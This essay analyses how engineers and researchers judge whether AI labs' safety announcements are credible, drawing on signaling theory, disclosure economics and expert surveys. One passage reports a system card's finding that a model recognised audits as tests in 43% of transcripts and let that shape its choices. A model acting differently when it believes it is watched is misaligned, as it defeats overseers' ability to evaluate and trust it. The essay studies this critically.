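# How technical audiences judge whether an AI lab's safety measures are credible

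## Labs, their safety announcements and the people who judge them

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Labs announce safety measures, such as rules for when to hold back a model, results of tests for dangerous abilities, or a delay in training. These measures address two broad worries. One is that people might misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The other is that a model might act against its developers' intentions in ways they do not notice or cannot stop.

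Outsiders can read the announcements but can rarely inspect the work behind them. They have to judge by cues, which are features of an announcement or its circumstances, such as how much the company seems to give up by adopting the measure, who else vouches for it, and what the company did last time. Engineers and researchers are among the most attentive readers, and they often reach opposite conclusions about the same announcement.

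### What labs announce

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has a table of capability thresholds, including the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's planned response to that threshold includes classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), access controls, and bounties for people who find ways around the safeguards. An adjacent column lists more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit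 to following alone. A reader who skims the table can easily mistake these recommendations for promises.

A lab publishes a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, also examined how far the model could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

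Labs sometimes withhold a model or release it in stages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in June, had explained this arrangement on the grounds that without safeguards, people could use the model's cybersecurity skills to do serious damage. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

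On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The stated purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei also announced that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related projects.

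Other announcements include the amount of computing resources a safety measure uses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is scarce for labs. To judge how large this overhead is, readers need to know what the 20% is a percentage of, because a fifth of one project's compute may be a tiny share of the company's total.

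Finally, a lab can let outsiders examine its work. Amodei had proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with some. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for several organizations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

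### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic introduces those measurements by admitting that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". Labs generally don't release the weights, or learned numbers, that make up their strongest models. They have a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Training runs take place inside data centers, so the public can't see when one starts or falls behind schedule. Labs seldom publish their compute budgets, which would show what share goes to safety. Readers see only the internal test results that a lab chooses to publish, described in the lab's own words.

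Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Anthropic's framework allows it to redact its published risk reports to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public and preserve privacy. Anthropic also redacts its public list of safety goals, partly so that attackers learn less about its defenses, but all full-time employees and the board see the full version. Outside readers can't tell from a redaction whether it protects the public or saves the company from embarrassment.

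Readers also can't infer much from a lab's silence. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and warned that the count could miss a good deal of work. A lab may not publish a result because it would help competitors or has national security implications, or because nobody wanted to write the paper. Staffing is just as hard to measure. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, had to use a rough estimate when she argued that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

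Outsiders instead piece together what they can from partial disclosures. In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training stages. Labs rarely share such data, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Within a day, readers on the forum LessWrong were trying to estimate Anthropic's compute use from a remark that most of its 2026 models had needed no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their discussion, in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), drew on clarifications that Anthropic staff had posted on X. One participant pointed out that the strongest models could have used more, since the remark covered only "most" models. Even these competent, careful readers ended up guessing at Anthropic's compute use, one of the most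 basic facts about its business.

State laws are beginning to provide another way to check AI companies' safety claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. Officials may therefore come to know more than the public does, but an engineer reading a system card still depends on what the company, or someone with access, chooses to publish.

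### Who the technical audiences are

The technical audience consists of software engineers, security specialists, machine-learning researchers and AI safety researchers. These groups overlap a good deal but differ in what they know and want. Some of their members work at a lab and read about the safety measures of another company or of another team at their own.

Software engineers mostly meet a lab as customers. They know from daily use what a model can do, what it costs and when it refuses a reasonable request, and they often see safeguards primarily as obstacles. Many discuss the industry on Hacker News, a site where users post links and vote on comments. Commenters there readily suspect commercial motives. In a December 2025 thread around a comment by kouteiheika, another user, jimbo808, called the safety-focused labs "the marketing department". Using the product helps engineers spot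 inflated claims about capabilities, but it helps them less in judging how a company decides to delay a training run.

Security specialists habitually ask for a demonstration, since in their field a vulnerability counts once somebody else can reproduce it. They meet at hacker and academic security conferences as well as online. Under staged release, some of the people best able to check claims about a model's hacking skills may need the lab's approval to use the full version.

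Machine-learning researchers can tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion. They are used to arguing about this at conferences and on X, where lab employees often reply directly. Many have worked for a lab, hope to work for one, or compete with one.

AI safety researchers tend to read labs' safety documents most closely, and they can be hard to satisfy. Many of them write on LessWrong, which has a long tradition of argument about catastrophic risk from AI. In November 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The post criticized Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior,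 so readers could not tell how far to discount the good results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covers these cards section by section, and in one heading of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about one of the risks. This audience also has its own biases. Many members know lab employees personally, and many have believed for years that the danger is grave, which can make them either grateful for any measure or contemptuous of a small one.

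### Safety theater and safety-washing

Skeptical readers tend to make two charges, often as if they were the same. The first comes from "security theater", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for security that is "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) gives an example in which nobody lies. A maternity ward put electronic tags on newborns so that an alarm would sound if someone carried a baby out. The United States had seen about 233 abductions in 22 years, against some 4 million births a year, a risk of about 1 in 375,000. Schneier concluded that the tags were there mainly to reassure mothers, and he thought this reasonable because it brought their fear closer to the real risk.

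Safety theater means visible safety measures that do little to reduce risk, whatever the intention behind them. Safety-washing means giving a misleading impression that a product is safe or that a company puts safety first. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims.

Suppose a lab adds a filter against questions about weapons, believes it works, and publishes its failure rate. If anyone can get past the filter by rephrasing the question, the filter is safety theater, but the lab has misled nobody. Another lab is safety-washing if it points to the filter in its chat product to advertise its models as safe, but sells the same model unfiltered to businesses. This is true even if the chat filter works very well.

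Researchers also use "safetywashing" in a narrower sense, to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns about this, and *Safetywashing* (2024) examines how it happens with benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models. If a safety score rises with general ability, a lab can report a safer model each time it builds a more capable one, even if it did no work specifically on safety. The 2024 paper proposes claiming an improvement only when safety has advanced separately from capability.

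Accusations of safety-washing are hard to settle because experts disagree about which approaches to AI safety are effective. Critics of greenwashing can at least measure a company's emissions. A lab that focuses on preventing hateful output may be avoiding the serious risks, or it may sincerely regard present harms as the serious ones. The accusation can then amount to little more than disagreement with the lab's research priorities.

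### Done, sincere, effective

Readers can avoid much of the confusion by asking separately whether the lab did what it says it did, whether it did so for the stated reason, and whether the measure reduces risk.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post about Anthropic's pretraining delay, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, mixed questions about the company's motive with questions about whether the pause was real. Archimedes asked whether there was any way to know if this was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. RogerDearnaley replied to the question of motive, writing that Anthropic was taking other costly steps and that Amodei had worried about safety since before the company existed. Jacob Young expected that someone would blow the whistle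 on a fake pause, which is evidence about whether it happened. Another commenter suspected a political purpose because the delay would end close to the seating of a new Congress. Nobody in the thread estimated how much risk six weeks of extra work would remove.

Someone with access to a lab's training logs and staffing records can often check easily whether it did what it says. Outsiders have a harder time. They can't confirm a claimed delay, for example, because they never saw the original plan. Labs also assess their own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, published by Anthropic, marks as complete, almost three months early, a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the participants in the company's bug bounty program. The result may well be right, but readers have to take it on trust because Anthropic both set the goal and ran the comparison.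 The goal also covers only finding jailbreaks, not closing them.

Whether a lab is sincere about safety rarely has a yes-or-no answer, because a company can want both safety and commercial benefit. Delaney and colleagues list three commercial incentives for safety research: reputation, regulation, and the chance that it makes products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. A safety measure can also work even if the motive for it is bad. If a lab holds back a model because it lacks the chips to serve it, and says the reason is safety, the statement is false, but attackers still do not get the model.

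Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to judge, and sincere people inside the lab can get it wrong. Part of the difficulty is who defines success. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer selects the risks, sets the thresholds and then judges its own safeguards sufficient. An outside review does not necessarily help, because it may not assess effectiveness. The yearly third-party review in Anthropic's framework covers whether the company followed its procedures and expressly excludes whether the outcomes were good. The value of a pause depends largely on how the lab uses the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns. He called them a good first step but asked for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

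Readers who cannot establish what a lab did tend to argue about its motives instead, because the lab's past conduct, its timing and, above all, its apparent sacrifices give them some public evidence of them. RogerDearnaley's defense of the delay relied on the apparent sacrifice, and it works only if a lab that was faking would have been unwilling to make the same one.

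## What signaling theory says about when to believe a safety claim

In economics, a separating signal is an act that fakers would be unwilling to copy. The standard account of how one works comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. In its numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, e, and 1 to everyone else. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it costs the more productive applicants only e/2 in money and effort, while it costs the others e. Getting the education raises an applicant's pay by 1, so the more productive applicants will get it if e/2 is less than 1, and the others won't if e is more than 1. For any e between 1 and 2, the employer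 can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education.

The same reasoning applies to a lab and its readers. Call a lab serious if it puts real effort into reducing risk, and unserious if it wants the reputation without the effort. (Real companies fall somewhere in between, and different teams in one company may fall in different places.) Let B be what a lab gains when readers believe it is serious, S the cost of some safety measure to a serious lab, and U the cost of the same measure to an unserious one. The measure separates the two kinds of lab when

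S < B < U

An expensive safety measure is evidence that a lab takes safety seriously only if an unserious lab would find it too expensive to copy. People who argue about safety announcements often overlook this and ask only whether the measure was expensive. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to a lab in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. Serious and unserious labs will both delay a release if the delay costs them $60 million, and neither will if it costs $300 million. Readers can use a delay to distinguish them only if it would cost a serious lab less than $100 million and an unserious lab more. This could happen if a serious lab spent the extra weeks on security work it wanted to do anyway, offsetting part of the lost revenue, while an unserious lab would bear the full loss.

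Spence reserves the word "signal" for things an applicant can change, and calls fixed attributes "indices". A chief executive's record of worrying about AI risk before founding the company works like an index because nobody can go back and fake it, though it may be a poor guide to how that person behaves under commercial pressure years later. Spence also assumes that employers eventually find out how productive their workers are and correct any mistaken beliefs about education. Readers of safety announcements rarely get this kind of correction, because a careless lab can go years without a visible disaster and a careful one can be unlucky. Mistaken ideas about which cues to trust can therefore last a long time.

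### How far an act should move a reader

Few real measures perfectly separate serious labs from unserious ones, since some serious labs will decline a given measure and some unserious ones will adopt it. In these cases, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how likely a lab is to be serious given that it adopted the measure.

If 40 of 100 labs are serious about safety, a reader who knows nothing else about a lab should give it a 40% chance of being serious. A statement from the lab that it puts safety first should not change that estimate, because all 100 labs would publish one. If the lab then does something that 60% of serious labs and 10% of unserious labs would do, the reader should raise the estimate to 80%, because 24 of the 40 serious labs and 6 of the 60 unserious ones would do it, and 24 is 80% of 30.

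How convincing an act is depends only on the ratio between the two percentages, which here is six to one. A drastic act that only 6% of serious labs and 1% of unserious labs would take is just as convincing. The result is also very sensitive to how often unserious labs would do the same thing, which is the number readers know least about. If 40% of them would, then 24 serious and 24 unserious labs would act this way, and the reader should raise their confidence that the lab is serious only to 50%. Much of the disagreement about safety announcements is probably about this number, although people rarely say so.

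Not taking the step is also evidence, but it is weaker than taking it. In the original example, 16 serious labs and 54 unserious ones don't take the step, so a reader who sees a lab skip it should lower the probability that the lab is serious from 40% to about 23%.

A second act of the same strength would raise the reader's estimate from 80% to 96% if it were independent of the first. Often it isn't, because labs tend to announce several measures at once, as Anthropic did when it presented its pretraining delay alongside a plan to move technical staff to safety projects. If a single decision to improve the company's image could have produced both, the second adds little evidence.

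The reader's starting point also matters. After the six-to-one act, a reader who began at 10% should be at 40%, and one who began at 70% should be at about 93%. They can agree about what the act shows and still disagree about the lab. Technical readers have unusually varied starting points because many have their own evidence from using the models or working with people at the company. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) studies a similar version of Spence's market, in which employers also have direct but imperfect information about the workers, and some have better information than others.

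### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it is no harder or riskier for the speaker when it is false than when it is true. Most sentences in a lab's announcement come close to this, but that alone is not a reason to ignore them.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled an informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The sender knows some quantity exactly, but in equilibrium (when neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone) reports only which of several ranges it falls in. Suppose a lab wants readers to be slightly less worried than they would be if they knew everything. If readers took exact figures at face value, the lab would report slightly lower ones. Readers would learn to correct for that, the lab would lower its figures further, and the figures would soon be useless.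 A few broad categories can still be informative, because the lab would have to move down a whole category to mislead anyone, and this might leave readers less worried than even the lab wants.

Sobel and Crawford found that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing from the message if their interests are directly opposed.

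How much a lab's interests differ from its readers' depends on the subject. A lab that reports a security hole to a program's maintainers normally wants the hole fixed, so they can take its word fairly readily. But when it tells a regulator that its safeguards are adequate, it would like the regulator to agree whether or not they are. Labs' published risk ratings, such as "very low" and "low", resemble the broad categories in the model, though labs would have reason to use vague words anyway because nobody can measure these risks precisely. Anthropic's decision to raise its rating from "very low" to "low" was cheap talk in the technical sense, but it was still somewhat informative because an unserious lab would have had less reason to publish the worse rating.

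*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that declarations of ethical commitment indicate ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than the companies that don't. "Beneficence signaling" means anything an AI developer does or publishes that people could take as evidence that its work benefits society. For any proposed signal, Rosenstock would ask how hard it is to send without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Companies can send easy signals without changing much, but a company that sends more demanding ones may fall behind its competitors. A signal can also lose its meaning once companies learn that it brings rewards and start sending it to get them.

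Rosenstock also warns against assuming that every misleading signal is deliberate, because then nobody can question what a signal means without accusing the sender of bad faith. Many arguments about safety theater make this mistake.

### Four ways to put a cost behind a claim

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can make a threat or promise costly. Leaders can sink costs, by incurring them now whatever happens later, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. Fearon's example of tied hands is a leader whose domestic public will punish a broken commitment.

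In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these features differently gives two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs. The AI examples in the table illustrate how a lab could use each mechanism.

| Mechanism | When the lab pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example |
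|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Delaying a training run by six weeks |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the lab pays if it breaks its word | Promising in public not to release a model until it passes a named test |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Running a monitoring system that uses scarce compute every day |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the lab recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building a high-security data center, then promising to train dangerous models only there |

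Sunk costs are the easiest signals to understand. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that labs have only a few months after a model's release before competition squeezes their margins, so every week of delay leaves them less time to make their finances work. If Ball is right, delaying a release is expensive, and delaying a training run may be too if it pushes back the release. But once a lab has paid a sunk cost, the payment doesn't stop it from going back to its old habits.

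Tied hands do affect later behavior, if two conditions hold. Someone has to notice a broken promise, and the lab has to suffer for it. Suppose a lab would gain G by breaking its promise, would lose P if people found out, and expects them to find out with probability d. If it cares only about money, it will keep its word when

d × P > G

If a lab would gain $200 million by breaking a promise and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. Promises about releases meet this condition more easily than promises about training, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. The lab can also withdraw the promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause, and then the penalty is whatever its audience chooses to impose. When the expected penalty does exceed the gain, readers can rely on the promise even if the lab isn't at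 all serious about safety. This makes tied hands (promises that carry a penalty if broken) unusual among signals, and is a reason to care more about how a promise could fail than about the character of the people who made it.

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in a country the United States has promised to defend. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is a series of installments. OpenAI's new monitoring, with its reported 20% compute overhead, works the same way. Some installments are hard to escape, for instance when closing the base would cost more than keeping it. If the sender can simply stop paying, Quek notes, it may need some form of tied hands to make future payments believable. Monitoring software is a weaker signal in this respect because outsiders wouldn't see anyone turn it off.

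A reducible cost is an upfront expense or effort that makes it easier for the sender to follow through. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. A government that builds bomb shelters would lose less in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Likewise, a lab that has already paid for a secure data center would save less by breaking its promise to use it.

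The best-known application of these ideas to AI is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. It gives AI examples of all four mechanisms, including public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), accounting tools that track the use of AI chips in data centers (installment costs), and investment in models whose workings people can more easily interpret (reducible costs). Oddly, it defines costly signals as those where the sender loses something if it backs down. This fits tied hands but leaves out sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

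The case study of private companies in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* covers the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions* describes the delay as showing a willingness to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that OpenAI's ChatGPT had seemed to set off. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so this praise for a competitor wasn't self-serving. But the delay is evidence that Anthropic was serious about safety only to the extent that a company that wasn't serious would have released Claude sooner in the same position. Judging that requires knowing whether Anthropic had a finished product and enough computing power to serve it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments,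 and that some signals are unintentional.

A more serious weakness of sunk and installment costs is that an insincere lab may gain more than a sincere one from being believed. The condition S < B < U assumed that both gain the same amount. If the insincere lab gains more and the cost is the same for both, no cost will deter it without also deterring the sincere lab. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this problem in a different setting, where the United States wants to convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from looking restrained, because it could wait and dominate its rivals later. It would therefore accept any fixed cost that a restrained state would accept.

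Something similar could happen with labs if the main benefit of a reputation for safety is that lawmakers see less need for strict rules. A serious lab already does most of what those rules would require, so it saves little by avoiding them. An unserious lab would save a lot, so it has more reason to make sacrifices for the reputation. In that case, an impressive sacrifice may be weak evidence that a lab is serious about safety, or even evidence against it.

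Patell and Guest describe two further problems that get worse as AI improves. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial next to what the sender could gain from a much more powerful system. The sender's intentions can also change, because new people take over or the same people see new opportunities. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options, for instance an escrow in which a state forfeits assets if it breaks its commitment and gets them back if it keeps it. A lab could put money in a similar escrow, but an outside body would still have to decide whether the lab had kept its commitment.

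### What to infer from silence

Readers also have to interpret what a lab leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed sellers who can withhold information about their products but can't lie about it. Both concluded that these sellers will reveal nearly everything, because buyers assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet.

Suppose five labs have tested a safeguard, and it blocked 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of attacks. Readers know the five results but not which lab got which. If nobody publishes, readers will assume each lab got the average, 60%. The labs with 80% and 100% publish because their results beat that average. The average among the remaining labs is now 40%, so the lab with 60% publishes too. That lowers the average to 30%, so the lab with 40% publishes. Only the lab with 20% is left, and readers can infer its result even if it never publishes.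 Economists call this unraveling.

If AI labs with good results always disclosed them, readers could treat every missing number as bad news. In practice, many sellers of all kinds withhold information without being penalized, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons for this as one of the main theoretical questions in the field. Several of the likely reasons apply to labs.

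Unraveling requires claims that readers can verify, because a lab with good results gains little by publishing them if a lab with poor results can report good ones too. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but not lie, at one end of a continuum and cheap talk, where the sender can lie freely, at the other. A benchmark score that anyone can reproduce through the public version of a model is close to verifiable disclosure. An internal test on an unreleased model is much closer to cheap talk, although legal penalties and the risk of leaks give the lab some reason not to lie outright.

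Labs also have legitimate secrets. In a modified example, there are ten labs, two with each result, and one lab in each pair can't publish because the details would help attackers. The labs that can publish and scored 60% or more still do so. The silent group now consists of the five labs that can't publish and the two that can but scored 20% and 40%. Their average result is about 51%, so readers assume that result for any silent lab. Both low scorers that could publish are better off saying nothing, because readers can't distinguish them from the labs with legitimate secrets. The same thing happens when readers can't tell whether a lab ran a test at all.

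Different readers may also want different things. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) showed that when customers care about different attributes of a product, a firm may not disclose the product's quality even if disclosure is free and the quality is high. A lab that publishes how much its very strict filter blocks might reassure safety researchers but put off the engineers who would have to work around it.

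Finally, readers have to notice when a lab leaves something out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which many receivers were not skeptical enough about missing information, and senders took advantage of this. The same could happen with a system card that runs to hundreds of pages. A specialist who expects a particular estimate will notice that it is missing, as the LessWrong critic of the Mythos 5.2 card did, but most people respond to what is on the page.

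*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote before the US election of November 2024, centers on the problem of legitimate secrets. Brundage calls an AI system or organization benign if it is not a significant danger to third parties. Under the essay's demanding standard, outsiders should have high confidence that the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or let thieves take the model. They should also be confident that its statements about risks and uses are accurate and complete, and that they would see signs of any change toward harmful intentions early enough to respond. Brundage thought no pre-release testing in the industry had come close to meeting this standard.

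Brundage warns that the information needed to show benignness may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Neutral auditors could help by confirming certain claims without publishing all the evidence. Requiring every company to share the same information would also help, because no company would then put itself at a disadvantage by going first. Brundage takes some encouragement from arms control, where rival states have inspected each other's nuclear sites, and from routine inspections of chemical factories that still protect trade secrets. The essay also proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, for instance by revealing that a lab gave its auditors a specially chosen model. In the condition for tied hands, these bounties raise d, the chance of discovery, so a smaller penalty is enough to keep a lab honest.

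Brundage hopes that credible evidence of a lab's caution would reduce the pressure on its competitors to cut corners, since they would know that the lab isn't doing so. Evidence of danger may increase that pressure.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a mathematical model of a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves, which reduces the chance of an accident that would hurt everyone, including the lab. But it suggests to a rival that the lab is making progress.

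The lab is either advanced, with a valuable lead that the rival could still take away, or less advanced. Let b be the lab's benefit from publishing, k its cost of preparing the warning, x the probability that the rival responds by speeding up its research, and K the lab's loss if that happens. The lab publishes when

b > k + K × x

K is larger for advanced labs because they have more to lose, so they keep quiet more often. The rival learns from a warning that the hazard is real, which makes rushing more dangerous, and that the sender may be ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. It speeds up only if it thinks the sender is likely enough to be advanced.

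A lab's decision to publish a warning and its rival's decision to speed up affect each other. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so many advanced labs would stay silent that most warnings would come from less advanced ones, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. If it never sped up, advanced labs would publish warnings freely, and the rival would benefit from speeding up. Under a wide range of conditions, the rival therefore speeds up only some of the time.

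In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of the labs with dangerous findings are advanced, and the rival benefits from speeding up if the chance that a warning came from an advanced lab is above 60%. When b is 4, about 18% of the advanced labs and 28% of the others publish warnings. Exactly 60% of warnings therefore come from advanced labs, so the rival is indifferent, and it speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If a larger outside reward raises b to 7, more labs of both kinds publish, but the rival speeds up every time. Warnings then raise the probability of an accident by 0.077 percentage points, instead of lowering it by 0.024. If b stays at 4 but labs can also report to defenders through a confidential channel with a slightly narrower reach, the rival speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk grows more than sixfold.

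Here the labs furthest ahead are the most likely to keep a dangerous finding to themselves, so silence from a leading lab is not very reassuring. This is close to the reverse of unraveling, where the sellers with the best results disclose them first.

The model also gives a precise meaning to the charge of fear-based marketing. If a lab's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, it will publish only when the protection outweighs the extra risk from a faster rival. Publishing is then good evidence that the warning makes people safer. The evidence is weaker if the lab also gains customers or prestige, because it might then publish a warning whose net effect on safety is bad. So the accusation of marketing, if correct, weakens the evidence even when every technical claim in the warning is true.

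Ding assumes the evidence of danger is verified, so the model's result can't help a reader who doubts the danger is real. The model also leaves out direct information about capabilities, whereas Anthropic published benchmark summaries with its warning. Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### Wealth, liability and the wish to slow rivals

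Even within this framework, a costly act may show something other than seriousness about safety. A lab may delay a model because it can easily afford to, because its lawyers are worried, or because it hopes to hold back its competitors. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a good signal for some jobs and useless for others, because its cost may be related to one ability and not another. Similarly, an act separates labs by whatever makes it less costly or more rewarding for some of them, and that may not be concern about safety.

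Suppose that in the earlier example, 20 of the 60 unserious labs are so rich that half of them would take the costly step for the publicity, while the other 40 still take it 10% of the time. Now 14 unserious labs and 24 serious ones take the step, so seeing a lab take it should raise a reader's confidence that the lab is serious from 40% to about 63%, instead of to 80%. If all 20 rich labs would take it, the figure is 50%. I think the objection about wealth deserves roughly this much weight. Wealth can make the step much weaker evidence, but the step stops being evidence at all only if unserious labs would take it as often as serious ones. Readers can partly correct for wealth by comparing the sacrifice with what the lab had to lose. For example, a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice for a company that was waiting for chips anyway.

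Fear of liability is a less damaging explanation, because a lab that expects lawsuits has a continuing reason to keep its safeguards working. But it will concentrate on harms that someone could sue over, and may neglect a catastrophe so large that no court could make it pay. Work on risks with no likely plaintiff is therefore better evidence that a lab takes safety seriously than work on harms already being litigated.

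A wish to slow rivals is most plausible as a lab's motive when the measure binds everyone. If a lab calls for rules that it already meets, most of the cost of complying falls on other companies. A delay that binds only the lab itself is harder to explain this way, because it gives rivals time to catch up, though the lab may be hoping that governments will make others follow. In Ding's model, warnings tend to speed rivals up, but this depends on rivals believing they can still catch the leader. If the lead looked insurmountable, a warning would discourage them from investing, and a lab that wanted to slow its competitors would have a good reason to publish one.

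None of these motives easily explains why a lab would publish an unflattering result about its own safeguards when no law requires it. Money does little to reduce the embarrassment, the admission may increase the lab's legal exposure, and competitors can quote it to customers. A lab could still admit to small faults so that readers trust it about large ones, so an admission counts most when it concerns something the lab badly needed to get right.

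## Surveys and experiments on trust in AI companies' claims

Signaling theory describes how a careful reader should weigh a lab's claims. To learn how people actually weigh them, some researchers have surveyed AI experts about their trust in companies, and others have run experiments that change one feature of a claim and measure whether people believe it more. The surveys mostly measured general trust, and although the experiments tested specific cues, their participants were nearly always members of the public rather than experts.

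### How far AI researchers trust companies

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the general public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew emailed those who seemed to live in the United States and received 1,013 responses between August 14 and October 31.

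Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Many of them doubted the government too, with 53% having little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively.

Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Industry researchers may have seen careful work that outsiders can't see, or they may prefer to think well of their employers. Researchers who distrust companies may also avoid working for them. Pew's data can't separate these explanations, but people in industry don't seem to be more trusting in general, because the two groups had similar confidence in the government.

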